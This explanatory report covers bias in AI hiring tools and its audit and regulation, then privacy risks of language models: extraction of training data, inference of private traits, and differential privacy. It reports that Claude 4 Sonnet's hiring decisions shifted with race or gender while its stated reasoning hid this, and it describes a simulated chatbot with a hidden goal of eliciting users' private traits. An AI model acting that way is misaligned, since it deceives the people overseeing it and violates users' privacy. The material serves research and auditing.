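A cruder version, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. An employer who can access a model only through a company's website can't use even the midpoint version. The tests covered only two races and two genders.

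Another technique, steering, pushes the model's internal state along a direction instead of moving it to a midpoint. Examples in *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) show that this can achieve little. The unsteered model already rambled, and steering often just changed the subject. One steered completion still contained the words "the women should always allow the men to start".

Later research has raised doubts about how much these edits remove. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that methods based on straight-line directions protect only against programs that look for straight-line patterns. A more flexible program can still recover race or gender from the edited state. They instead train a small network to produce a version of the state that is independent of gender but keeps enough other information for a second network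 to rebuild the original when also given the gender. On short biographies, this method preserved more information about people's professions than earlier methods that leaked the same amount of gender information.

Information about gender can be removed completely only if gender is unrelated to everything worth keeping. If most nurses in the data are women, the word "nurse" is a clue to gender, so a model that keeps all the information about profession also keeps some about gender. Simai and colleagues tested whether a program could recover gender, which is a stricter standard than whether a model would use it in a decision.

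A model can also make fair decisions while its internal state contains information that could make them unfair. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model showed no racial bias in its approvals, but the difference between its internal states for Black and White applicants grew from layer to layer.

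When the researchers magnified this difference and added it to the model's middle layers, they could reverse nearly all the decisions in some tests. In Gemma 3, pushing White applicants' states towards the Black average had a much larger effect than pushing Black applicants' states towards the White average. Qwen2.5 showed the reverse pattern. The researchers multiplied the difference by up to 40, so the experiment shows that information about race can change a decision, but not that it does so in ordinary use. An audit of the model's answers alone would not detect this possibility.

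### Two aims that can conflict

All these remedies aim mainly at equal treatment, meaning that two applicants who differ only in group membership get the same decision. Another aim is equal outcomes, meaning that an employer selects the same share of each group.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires five years' experience as an electrician. Because the trade used to exclude women, 50 of the men have the experience but only 30 of the women do. The employer has 80 interviews to offer.

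| Policy | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Interview everyone with the experience | 50 | 30 |
| Interview the same share of each group | 40 | 40 |

The first policy treats identical applicants the same, but men are much more likely to get an interview. The second equalises the outcomes by turning away ten experienced men and interviewing ten women without the experience, so the decision for these twenty applicants depends on their sex.

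Even a model with no trace of gender in its internal state would follow the first policy if it applied the experience requirement correctly. If the job doesn't need five years' experience, the employer might narrow the gap without treating anyone differently by lowering the requirement. Otherwise, the employer has to choose between the two aims.

Equal treatment can disadvantage disabled people. For example, if an online test does not work with software that reads the screen aloud, giving it to every applicant excludes those who are blind. Wang and colleagues explain that this is why the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 emphasises reasonable accommodation, such as a different format or extra time. A model that ignored disability might ignore a request for accommodation, or mark down an applicant for a two-year employment gap caused by medical treatment.

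Wang and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may help explain why post-training has served disabled candidates worse than women and Black candidates. Accommodation also has side effects. Some studies found that the Act did not improve disabled people's employment, or even reduced it, partly because employers expected extra costs. Equal outcomes would not fully solve the problem either, because disabled applicants could do well on average even if every blind applicant were rejected.

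### Audits and the law

American regulators have used the four-fifths rule to test for unequal outcomes since 1978. An auditor divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group and treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 40/50 = 0.8, which just passes.

Applying the rule to the figures that Wang and colleagues compared shows how much it can miss.

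| Comparison | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models choose disabled candidates 6% less often | 0.94 | Passes |
| Models choose women 13% more often than men | 0.88 | Passes |
| Human employers respond to Black candidates 32% less often | 0.68 | Fails |
| Human employers respond to disabled candidates 41% less often | 0.59 | Fails |

A selection ratio of 0.94 can still affect many people. If an employer selects 50% of other applicants and 47% of disabled ones, 300 fewer disabled people are selected for every 10,000 who apply. If the same penalty applied at four successive stages, the overall ratio would be 0.94⁴, or 0.78, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The rule is only a guide, and a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant.

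The ratio can also be too imprecise. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in a study of Texas teaching applications by Gaebler, Tambe and others, the ratio indicated some disparities but did not support strong conclusions. The correspondence audit gave clearer results, but it tests equal treatment, so it cannot replace a comparison of outcomes.

New York City requires employers to publish such ratios. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first in the country to regulate automated hiring tools, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). Since July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on such a tool has had to have it audited independently at least once a year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The audit covers sex, race and combinations of the two, so it could reveal a penalty for Black men. It does not have to cover disability, and the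 law sets no minimum ratio.

Enforcement has been weak. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors had found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, predicts that the department will enforce more aggressively across its work in general.

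The European Union has postponed its main rules on high-risk AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs among high-risk uses, for which the Act requires human oversight and checks for bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. They will not apply to a private employer's system that is already in use by then unless its design changes significantly. Existing laws against discrimination still apply.

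*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU has only delayed the problem, and that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and the changes to it mostly cosmetic. But one change could help with the difficulty of measuring bias when identity is hidden. Employers as well as developers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once the bias is corrected.

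The dispute over equal treatment and equal outcomes has reached the US federal government. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that federal officials argued in a June 2026 memo that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts Title VII, the main law against employment discrimination. The memo could leave more of the enforcement to states and private lawsuits, such as the case against Workday, but it cannot repeal the law, which Congress amended in 1991 to cover unequal outcomes explicitly.

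### Can a human reviewer catch the bias?

An and colleagues call human oversight essential, especially for candidates from groups that a model disadvantages. A recruiter can ask about a gap in employment, arrange an accommodation or overrule an obvious mistake.

Recruiters who searched for candidates themselves have produced fairer lists than automatic matching, but a model's biased recommendations can sway the people who review them. The model's explanation may not help reviewers notice the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, and a reviewer would have read a plausible argument about qualifications.

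A reviewer who reads applications one at a time cannot tell that a model is selecting 47% of one group and 50% of another, and a recruiter who sees only the shortlist cannot see whom the model wrongly excluded. Reviewers could check for both if employers gave them each group's selection rate and a random sample of rejected applications.

People have prejudices too. Wang and colleagues' rough comparison of models with human employers suggests that a human reviewer who overruled a model could make the decisions less fair.

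## How often do models reveal private facts, and can they infer facts they never saw?

Language models sometimes repeat private facts from their training text, but how often depends on the model, the fact and the test. One model completed about a fifth of the email addresses in a sample when given the text that preceded them. Other models recovered almost none when the prompt contained no hint of the answer. Models are much better at working out someone's age, home town or job from that person's writing, and they can do this for people who do not appear in their training data.

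### The first leaks

Nicholas Carlini and others showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could output parts of its training text word for word. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), they recovered 604 memorized examples, of which 46 named individuals and 32 contained contact details. They were looking for memorized text, so these numbers do not measure how often an ordinary user would have come across it.

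Post-training did not stop such leaks. Milad Nasr and others reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that ChatGPT could output memorized training text, some of it personal. Researchers have since recovered copyrighted text from commercial models.

The best-known leak from a real product involved Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that played a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Its developer, Scatter Lab, also ran a dating advice service, where people submitted their conversations from the messaging app KakaoTalk. *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (Kim, 2021) reported that after the chatbot began giving out users' personal details, it came out that the company had reused these conversations. The data came from about 600,000 people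 and included information on 200,000 children under 14, according to the technology news site Verdict.

South Korea's data protection regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) in April 2021 for eight violations of privacy law. Four years later, a Seoul court ordered the company to compensate users (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer ordered to compensate victims in privacy-breach class action*). The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

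The chatbot Lee Luda selected its replies from a database of real messages, so its leaks do not show what the model had memorized in its parameters.

### Completing a document

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) measured how often a model completes a personal detail when given the text that came before it in the training text. The researchers used Pythia, a family of base models from 2023 whose training text is public. They searched that text with software for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. Many results were false alarms, such as ten-digit numbers that weren't phone numbers, so the researchers checked a sample by hand and kept 483 genuine details.

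Each model then received up to 80 tokens of the preceding text and continued it with the most likely tokens. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6% of the details exactly, compared with 2.7% for the smallest, which has 160 million.

| Type of detail | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers without a country code | 1.6% | 3.3% |
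| Phone numbers with a country code | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| All 483 details | 2.7% | 13.6% |

The phone number results are based on very few cases. The 4.9%, for example, represents four phone numbers. Models completed area codes about five times as often as whole phone numbers, and an area code can reveal roughly where someone lives.

Subramani and colleagues estimate that the training text contains about 12.6 million genuine email addresses. If the addresses in their sample were typical, the largest model could complete about 2.5 million of the total. This estimate is rough because the researchers sampled separately from five kinds of text, such as academic writing and dialogue, instead of drawing at random from the whole collection.

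The effect of longer training is unclear. According to the paper's abstract, models memorize more with more training, but its results show that the largest model's answers were about as close to the true details halfway through training as at the end.

The test detects memorization well but poorly represents a real leak, because someone who has the text just before an email address usually has the address as well. The Pythia models also had no post-training, so the results don't show how often a chatbot would give out an address in conversation.

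### Memory or guesswork?

Suppose a web page gives an office's fax number as 020 7946 0124 and then its phone number as 020 7946 0123. If a model is given the page up to the end of the fax number and completes the phone number correctly, it may have memorized the page, or it may have copied the first ten digits of the fax number and guessed the last. The same ambiguity arises when an email address follows its owner's name, because the model may have guessed the address from the name.

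Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that guesses of this kind account for most reported leaks. They measure how strongly a prompt hints at the answer by the overlap between the two:

c = length of the longest string that the prompt and the answer share / length of the answer

In the example, the fax and phone numbers share ten of eleven digits, so c is about 0.91. The researchers adjust the calculation for email addresses and phone numbers, but the principle is the same.

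One study tested three models, with 560 million to 13 billion parameters, on email addresses and phone numbers from their own training text in 32 languages. Given the text that preceded each one, the largest model correctly completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The details it got right overlapped much more with the preceding text.

| Type of detail | Average overlap when correct | Average overlap when wrong |
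|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When the researchers counted only prompts with weaker hints, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language. Many of the phone numbers the model completed followed a fax number or neighbouring extension that differed by only a digit or two.

The models did even worse when they received a person's name instead of the original text, giving the right email address in at most 0.06% of cases. About four fifths of the correct addresses were at Gmail, and the part before the @ sign closely matched the owner's name. With strong enough hints, the models could also complete addresses that were not in their training text, which they can only have guessed.

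Luo and colleagues then tried eight methods of detecting whether a text containing an email address had been in the training data. Most scores were between 0.5 (no better than guessing) and 0.6. If most of the personal details in Luo and colleagues' sample were rare, this fits the *HUBBLE* experiment, in which passages that appeared only once left a weak trace.

The study makes a strong case that researchers should check for hints before they report a leak. Subramani and colleagues did not do this, so some of the 13.6% they reported may be guesses. Their largest model completed 14% of the IP addresses. Names are less likely to explain that result, but the preceding text may have contained similar addresses, as server logs often do.

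However, a model may have memorized an address that it could also have guessed from a strong hint, so excluding all prompts with strong hints can understate how much it has memorized. The three models were also small by current standards and had no post-training. A correct guess still reveals the address, so the distinction between guessing and memorization matters mainly for the remedy. Deleting a page from the training data would not stop a model from guessing what was on it.

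### Later training can bring private facts to the surface

*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, August 2026) tested much larger models for recall that guessing could not explain. It used emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A federal regulator published the emails during its investigation. The researchers discarded every email address that followed from its owner's name by a standard pattern and chose 200 of the rest. As a control, they made up 100 employees with addresses that did not appear in the emails.

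Researchers tested three instruction-tuned models and counted an address as recalled if a model gave it exactly in at least one of ten tries. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest, recalled 31 of the 200 real addresses (15.5%).

The researchers then trained the models further on factual questions that were unrelated to Enron and contained no personal information of the kind they were testing. Recall rose in all three models. The models also listed more real addresses when the researchers asked for Enron addresses without naming anyone.

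| Model | Parameters | Recalled before | Recalled after | Real addresses listed before | Real addresses listed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 5.0% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 15.5% | 37.0% | 50 | 83 |

The models never gave any of the invented addresses, and the share of DeepSeek-V3.1's listed addresses that were real stayed at 82%, so the models were not simply producing more addresses of every kind. Fewer refusals cannot explain DeepSeek-V3.1's increase, the largest of the three, because it refused 8.78% of the requests both before and after the training. The two smaller models refused somewhat less often after the training, which may account for part of their increases.

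Earlier research found that reinforcement learning can help a model retrieve facts it already stores. Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment suggests that this effect can extend to private facts that the reinforcement learning did not cover. General ability and refusals changed little in the experiment, so a developer who tested only those before releasing a model could miss the effect.

The control is slightly less strict than it looks. No model could have guessed the invented addresses, because they contained arbitrary numbers, but some of the real ones may have followed less common patterns, such as a nickname and a surname, and guessing these could explain some of the recall. Zhang and Mireshghallah also report each model's results from the point in training where it did best. This tends to exaggerate an increase, though the rise from 31 to 74 addresses is far too large for that choice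 alone to explain.

It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. The experiment covered only email addresses from one American company, Enron. Researchers have copied and shared Enron's emails for two decades, so these addresses appear in more places than most people's do. The experiment doesn't show whether further training would also expose home addresses, medical details or facts that appeared on a single web page.

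The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Luo and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, mostly on obscure web pages, and found almost no genuine recall. Zhang and Mireshghallah's smallest model has 8 billion parameters, and before the extra training it recalled only one address in 200. High rates appeared only in much larger models and for much-copied text. This fits *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026), which also used Enron data and reports that extraction increases with a model's size and with repetition in its training text.

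### What models associate with a name

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, built a tool for checking what a chatbot associates with a person's name. It asks the model about up to 50 kinds of personal fact, from eye colour to criminal convictions, using several wordings, and measures how consistent the answers are.

The researchers first tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Grok-3, on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. For the famous people, the larger models' answers about religion, party membership and sexual orientation were often more than 80% correct. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were similarly accurate on dates of birth. Those answers are unlikely to have come from guessing, since a random guess at a full date has less than a one in 35,000 chance of being right.

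The models gave less consistent answers about the invented people, but consistency was not a reliable sign of truth. For example, several models repeatedly described people as ambidextrous, although ambidexterity is rare.

Because of the cost, the researchers tested only GPT-4o on ordinary people. They recruited 303 residents of 19 EU countries, who entered their own names, chose three facts each and judged the answers. GPT-4o's first guess was right 45% of the time, but its accuracy varied widely.

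| Fact | People who chose it | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

The second row shows how a model can be right about someone without having any information about them. The correct answer was presumably zero for nearly everyone, and models tended to answer zero by default. A model that labeled everyone heterosexual would also usually be right.

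Names also offer clues. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background judged 50.3% of the answers correct, compared with 28.4% among those who did not. A Portuguese surname makes it more likely that someone speaks Portuguese, whether or not the person appears in the training data. GPT-4o did slightly worse with rare names (45.6%) than with common ones (50.0%). If it had memorized facts about many of the participants, it should have done better with rare names, because they point to a single person.

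GPT-4o was wrong about most people's jobs, even though 83% of the participants who asked about their job said the information was online. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025), an earlier paper, offers a possible reason. Models tend to treat people who rarely appear in training data as members of broad groups, which limits how well the models can reconstruct details unique to one person.

Staufer and Morehouse doubt that guessing is the whole explanation. GPT-4o did fairly well even on less common traits such as blue eyes, and 60.8% of its answers were right when the participant had seen or put the information online, compared with 32.2% otherwise. Neither result is conclusive. Facts that people often put online, such as their sex, are also among the easiest to guess from a name. The tool also gave the model the first two characters of the right answer, mixed in with random pairs. For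 a trait with only a few possible values, this is the kind of hint Luo and colleagues warn about. The tool compared each name with an unnamed person to correct for such effects, but this may not have removed them entirely.

A follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), concludes that one cannot tell from a correct answer alone how a model reached it. The model may have memorized a record, inferred the fact from clues, combined separate pieces of information or given the most common answer.

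The participants called only 4% of the answers a violation of their privacy and were unsure about another 9%. Even among the correct answers, they objected to just 5%. Yet 72% of the participants wanted to be able to make models erase or correct what they generate about them.

The choice of facts may explain part of this apparent indifference. The 155 EU residents in a separate survey were most concerned about their phone number, residence and medical conditions, but fewer than 3% of the tool's users tested their phone number or a medical condition. Most users were therefore judging whether a chatbot's guess at their sex or hair colour was intrusive. Both samples also came from an online panel whose members were mostly young and male.

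### Inferring private traits from a person's writing

A model can infer little about a person from their name alone, but much more from what they have written. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a hook turn, an unusual driving manoeuvre used mainly in Melbourne. The comment doesn't mention a city, but GPT-4 correctly named Melbourne.

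To see how often models can infer personal traits, the researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 users of the discussion site Reddit. They read each person's comments and recorded what they could work out about eight traits, sometimes with the help of a search engine. Nine models then tried to infer the same traits from the comments alone. GPT-4's first guess matched the human answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did so 95.2% of the time.

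| Trait | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The researchers scored the models only on the 1,066 traits that a human reader had been at least quite certain about, which is about a quarter of the 4,160 possible ones (520 people with eight traits each). GPT-4's 85.5% score therefore doesn't mean that it could infer that share of any Reddit user's traits. The researchers also treated the human answers as correct, so the test could not catch a mistake that people and models had both made.

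The practical difference is speed and cost. A stalker or an employer could always read through someone's old comments, but people took about 112 hours to label the 520 profiles. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much and were about 240 times faster, which would cut the work to around half an hour.

Models can also infer private facts during a conversation. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with a hidden goal of learning its users' location, age and sex. It guessed correctly 59.2% of the time, even though the simulated users had instructions not to reveal these facts. Both sides of the conversation were language models, so real people might reveal more or less.

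Unlike a leak, a correct inference doesn't require the model to have stored anything about the person. To identify the commuter's city, GPT-4 needed to have learned a fact about traffic in Melbourne, but nothing about the commuter. A leak can expose only what was in the training text, whereas a model can draw inferences from any text it is given, including a message written yesterday. Staab and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the Reddit comments and found only a few common quotations and web addresses.

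A developer who wanted to prevent such inferences by changing the training data would have to remove the general knowledge behind them, which would make the model worse at answering harmless questions about driving in Melbourne. More capable models also tend to infer traits more accurately. Llama 2 got 51% of the traits right with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

Removing obvious clues from a text only partly stops a model from inferring private facts about the writer. When Staab and colleagues used commercial software to delete places, dates, numbers and other identifying details, GPT-4's accuracy at guessing location fell from about 86% to 55%. The software worked best on traits people had stated outright, for which overall accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For traits a reader had to piece together from several clues, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%.

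GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer tests cover more than comments. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) gave models the posts and pictures of more than 500 invented social media users and asked them to infer 12 private traits. The models were faster and more accurate than human readers. Using invented profiles protects real people's privacy, but these profiles may contain clearer clues than real ones. Another limitation is that other language models graded the answers.

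AI assistants create a further risk because they can write messages for people whose private facts they know. Suppose an assistant books a hotel room and asks for a fridge to store insulin. The message never mentions diabetes, but hotel staff could easily guess it. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for this by giving a second model only the outgoing message and up to three guesses at a private trait of the person it was sent on behalf of. In this example, the private trait would be the diabetes, not the request for a fridge. Like GPT-4 with the commuter, the second model needs no stored information about the person.

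### True details in false stories

Some of the most serious complaints concern answers that mix true personal details with false ones. In March 2025, noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. The chatbot answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to kill a third. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

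These details made the accusation more damaging, because someone who knew the man would recognise him and might therefore believe the rest. The model may have guessed some of the details rather than memorised them, and as Staufer and colleagues point out, its answer alone cannot show which it did.

A year earlier, noyb had complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. A wrong birthday is much less harmful than an accusation of murder, but probably much more common. In the name audit, GPT-4o gave the right date of birth for only 4% of the ordinary people who asked, though the tool handled dates poorly and may have understated the model's accuracy.

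In another case, Microsoft's Copilot falsely said that a German court reporter had committed crimes he had covered, plausibly because his name often appeared near descriptions of them. Staufer describes a model's links between people and facts as statistical, and such a link between a name and a crime does not necessarily show whether the person committed the crime or wrote about it. But Copilot also searches the web, so it may have misread articles it had just found rather than relied on its parameters.

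Such cases show that chatbots tell false stories about real people, but not how often. The Norwegian man and the court reporter both found out by asking a chatbot about themselves. If an employer or a neighbour asks instead, the person may never learn what it said.

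## What can keep personal data out of a model's answers?

Developers can remove personal data before training, limit how much a model learns from any single passage, or block private facts when the model answers. Removing repeated text greatly reduces memorization with few drawbacks. A method called differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on what the model learns from each passage, but the main model trained with it from the start performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Filters on answers are easy to add but leave the facts in the model's parameters, and European regulators disagree about whether such a model contains personal data.

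### Removing duplicates and personal details

A model is much more likely to memorize text that appears many times in its training data, so developers delete repeated documents and passages, a process called deduplication. In 2021, Katherine Lee and colleagues found a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a popular collection of web text. Models trained on a deduplicated version produced memorized text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. A year later, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training text, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. Both teams used models that are small by current standards, but repetition also strongly affected memorization in the *HUBBLE* experiment's model with 8 billion parameters.

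Deduplication misses facts that are repeated in different text. If fifty business directories list a plumber's mobile number, each with its own layout and description, software that looks for matching documents or long matching passages will keep all fifty pages. The model will still be trained on the number fifty times.

Developers also remove personal details from the training data, which is called scrubbing. Software can find email addresses and phone numbers by their format, and a trained program can pick out names. The European Union's national data protection authorities, which work together as the European Data Protection Board, drafted guidelines on collecting training data in July 2026. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* advise developers to avoid websites that typically contain certain kinds of data, filter what they collect and, where feasible,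 replace real details with synthetic ones.

Subramani and colleagues found that software for scrubbing personal data from training text sometimes flags text that isn't personal data. It can also miss a home address that someone described in words. Deleting every name would remove more personal data, but a model trained on the result couldn't identify the author of *Hamlet*. Staab and colleagues found that models can still infer private facts from clues left after scrubbing.

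### Deleting one person's details can expose another's

How likely a model is to reveal one person's details can depend on which other people's details are in its training text. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses into encyclopedia articles, using each address only once. They trained GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on these articles. Then they gave it 25,000 snippets of web text to continue and searched its output for the addresses.

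Next, the researchers deleted the addresses the model had revealed and repeated the training from the same starting point. The deleted addresses disappeared from the output, but new ones appeared. The snippets stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of deletion. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs do not explain this, because five models retrained without deletions revealed fewer distinct addresses.

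The first model was probably already close to producing the newly exposed addresses, since it assigned them a higher probability than it assigned to addresses that never appeared in any output.

Adding people's details had a larger effect. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from a tenth to all of them. The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57 of them, while the model trained on all of them revealed 141 from that same half. The largest increase they reported was about 7.5 times, though it started from only a handful of addresses. These results come from picking each word at random from the most likely candidates. When the software always picked the most likely word, the increase was small or absent.

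Training a model on new text can make it reveal personal data it learned earlier, and similar names seem to cause much of this effect. In one experiment, a model revealed 177 addresses only after it had trained on later text. When the researchers removed everything that matched the names in those addresses from the later text and repeated the training, the model revealed only 10 of them. A company that trains its chatbot on data about a new customer called Maria could therefore make it easier to extract the address of another Maria already in the training data.

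Borkar and colleagues studied only email addresses and the further training of fairly small models, so it is uncertain how often deleting one person's data from a large chatbot's training data would expose someone else's. But a developer who deletes one person's data has reason to test the new model for other people's details as well.

### Differential privacy

Deduplication and scrubbing only help with text that the software recognises as repeated or private. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits the influence of every training record, whatever it contains. A training method M has this property if, for any two sets of training data D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set of outcomes S,

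P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here M(D) is the model that results from training on D. Training involves random choices, so the same data can lead to different models, and P is the probability over those choices. S is a set of possible outcomes, such as all those in which the model reveals a certain phone number. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny amount by which the difference can exceed that limit.

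In the earlier example of a document that ends with six digits of a phone number, a model trained without the document would produce those digits one time in a million. With ε = 2, a model trained with it may produce them at most e^ε times as often, or about 7.4 times in a million. An ordinary model that had memorized the digits might produce them half the time.

The same limit applies to someone who examines the model to find out whether the document was in the training data. If they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it was, the last column gives the highest confidence they could justify from the model. The table leaves out δ.

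| ε | e^ε | Highest chance of producing the digits | Highest confidence that the document was included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in a million | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.3% | 99.97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | No limit | Over 99.99% |

These are upper limits, and actual leaks may be much rarer. Still, readers learn little from the label "differentially private" unless the developer also states ε.

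Developers achieve the guarantee by adding noise during training. Ordinary training works out how each passage in a batch would change the parameters and applies the average. The private version changes this to

update = [sum of gᵢ × min(1, C / length of gᵢ) + noise] / B

where gᵢ is the change that passage i calls for, C is the maximum length allowed and B is the number of passages in the batch. If C is 1 and a passage with an unusual phone number calls for a change of length 20, the software shrinks it to 1. It then adds random numbers large enough to obscure what any one passage contributed. A rule of grammar survives because hundreds of thousands of passages push the parameters in the same direction, and together they outweigh the noise.

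### What the guarantee costs

Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, in September 2025. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), it was then the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps, each with about 518,000 sequences, because the noise added for privacy degrades training less when batches are large.

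Google gave a model trained with differential privacy the first 50 tokens of each of about a million samples from its training text and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. Google found no memorized text, even when it counted continuations that were only 90% right. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized a detectable amount.

The price was a large loss of ability.

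| Test | VaultGemma 1B (2025) | Gemma 3 1B (2025) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |

Gemma 3 is an imperfect comparison because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older training text and design. But the gap is widest on trivia, as one would expect. A fact about an obscure battle may appear in only one document, just as a fact about a private person may, so the noise hides both.

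Private training also makes models state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data and had it write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the statements were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The drop at ε = 16 could be due to chance. For science articles, the share fell from 56.1% to about 53.6% at both settings.

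Ramesh and colleagues found that privately trained models produced errors in place of rare facts, though they had expected the training mainly to stop models from producing those facts. The noise added during training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. In a hospital, a model that protects patients' records could therefore be more likely to invent a detail in a discharge summary.

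Applying differential privacy only in later training has smaller drawbacks, and Ramesh and colleagues found that it did not noticeably damage what the model had already learned. But it protects only the data added at that stage. The *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorized personal details in pretraining.

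### Why VaultGemma still completed some text

A harder test contradicted Google's finding of no memorization. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) used 14,460 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage had only one continuation in the collection, and the researchers left out repetitive ones that would be easy to guess.

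VaultGemma completed 7.6% of these passages exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which has twice as many parameters and a similar training recipe, completed 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B completed 10.7%. With five tries per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%. Some completions may have been guesses, but in one case the model correctly finished a long string of random-looking characters, which it could hardly have guessed.

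The guarantee covers one sequence at a time, so this result is consistent with it. Each copy of a repeated sequence counts as a separate record, and for k copies the limit e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 2 and five copies, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million chance could rise to about 2%. With seven copies, it is about 1.2 million, which no longer limits that chance at all. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, although it used most sources fewer than three times.

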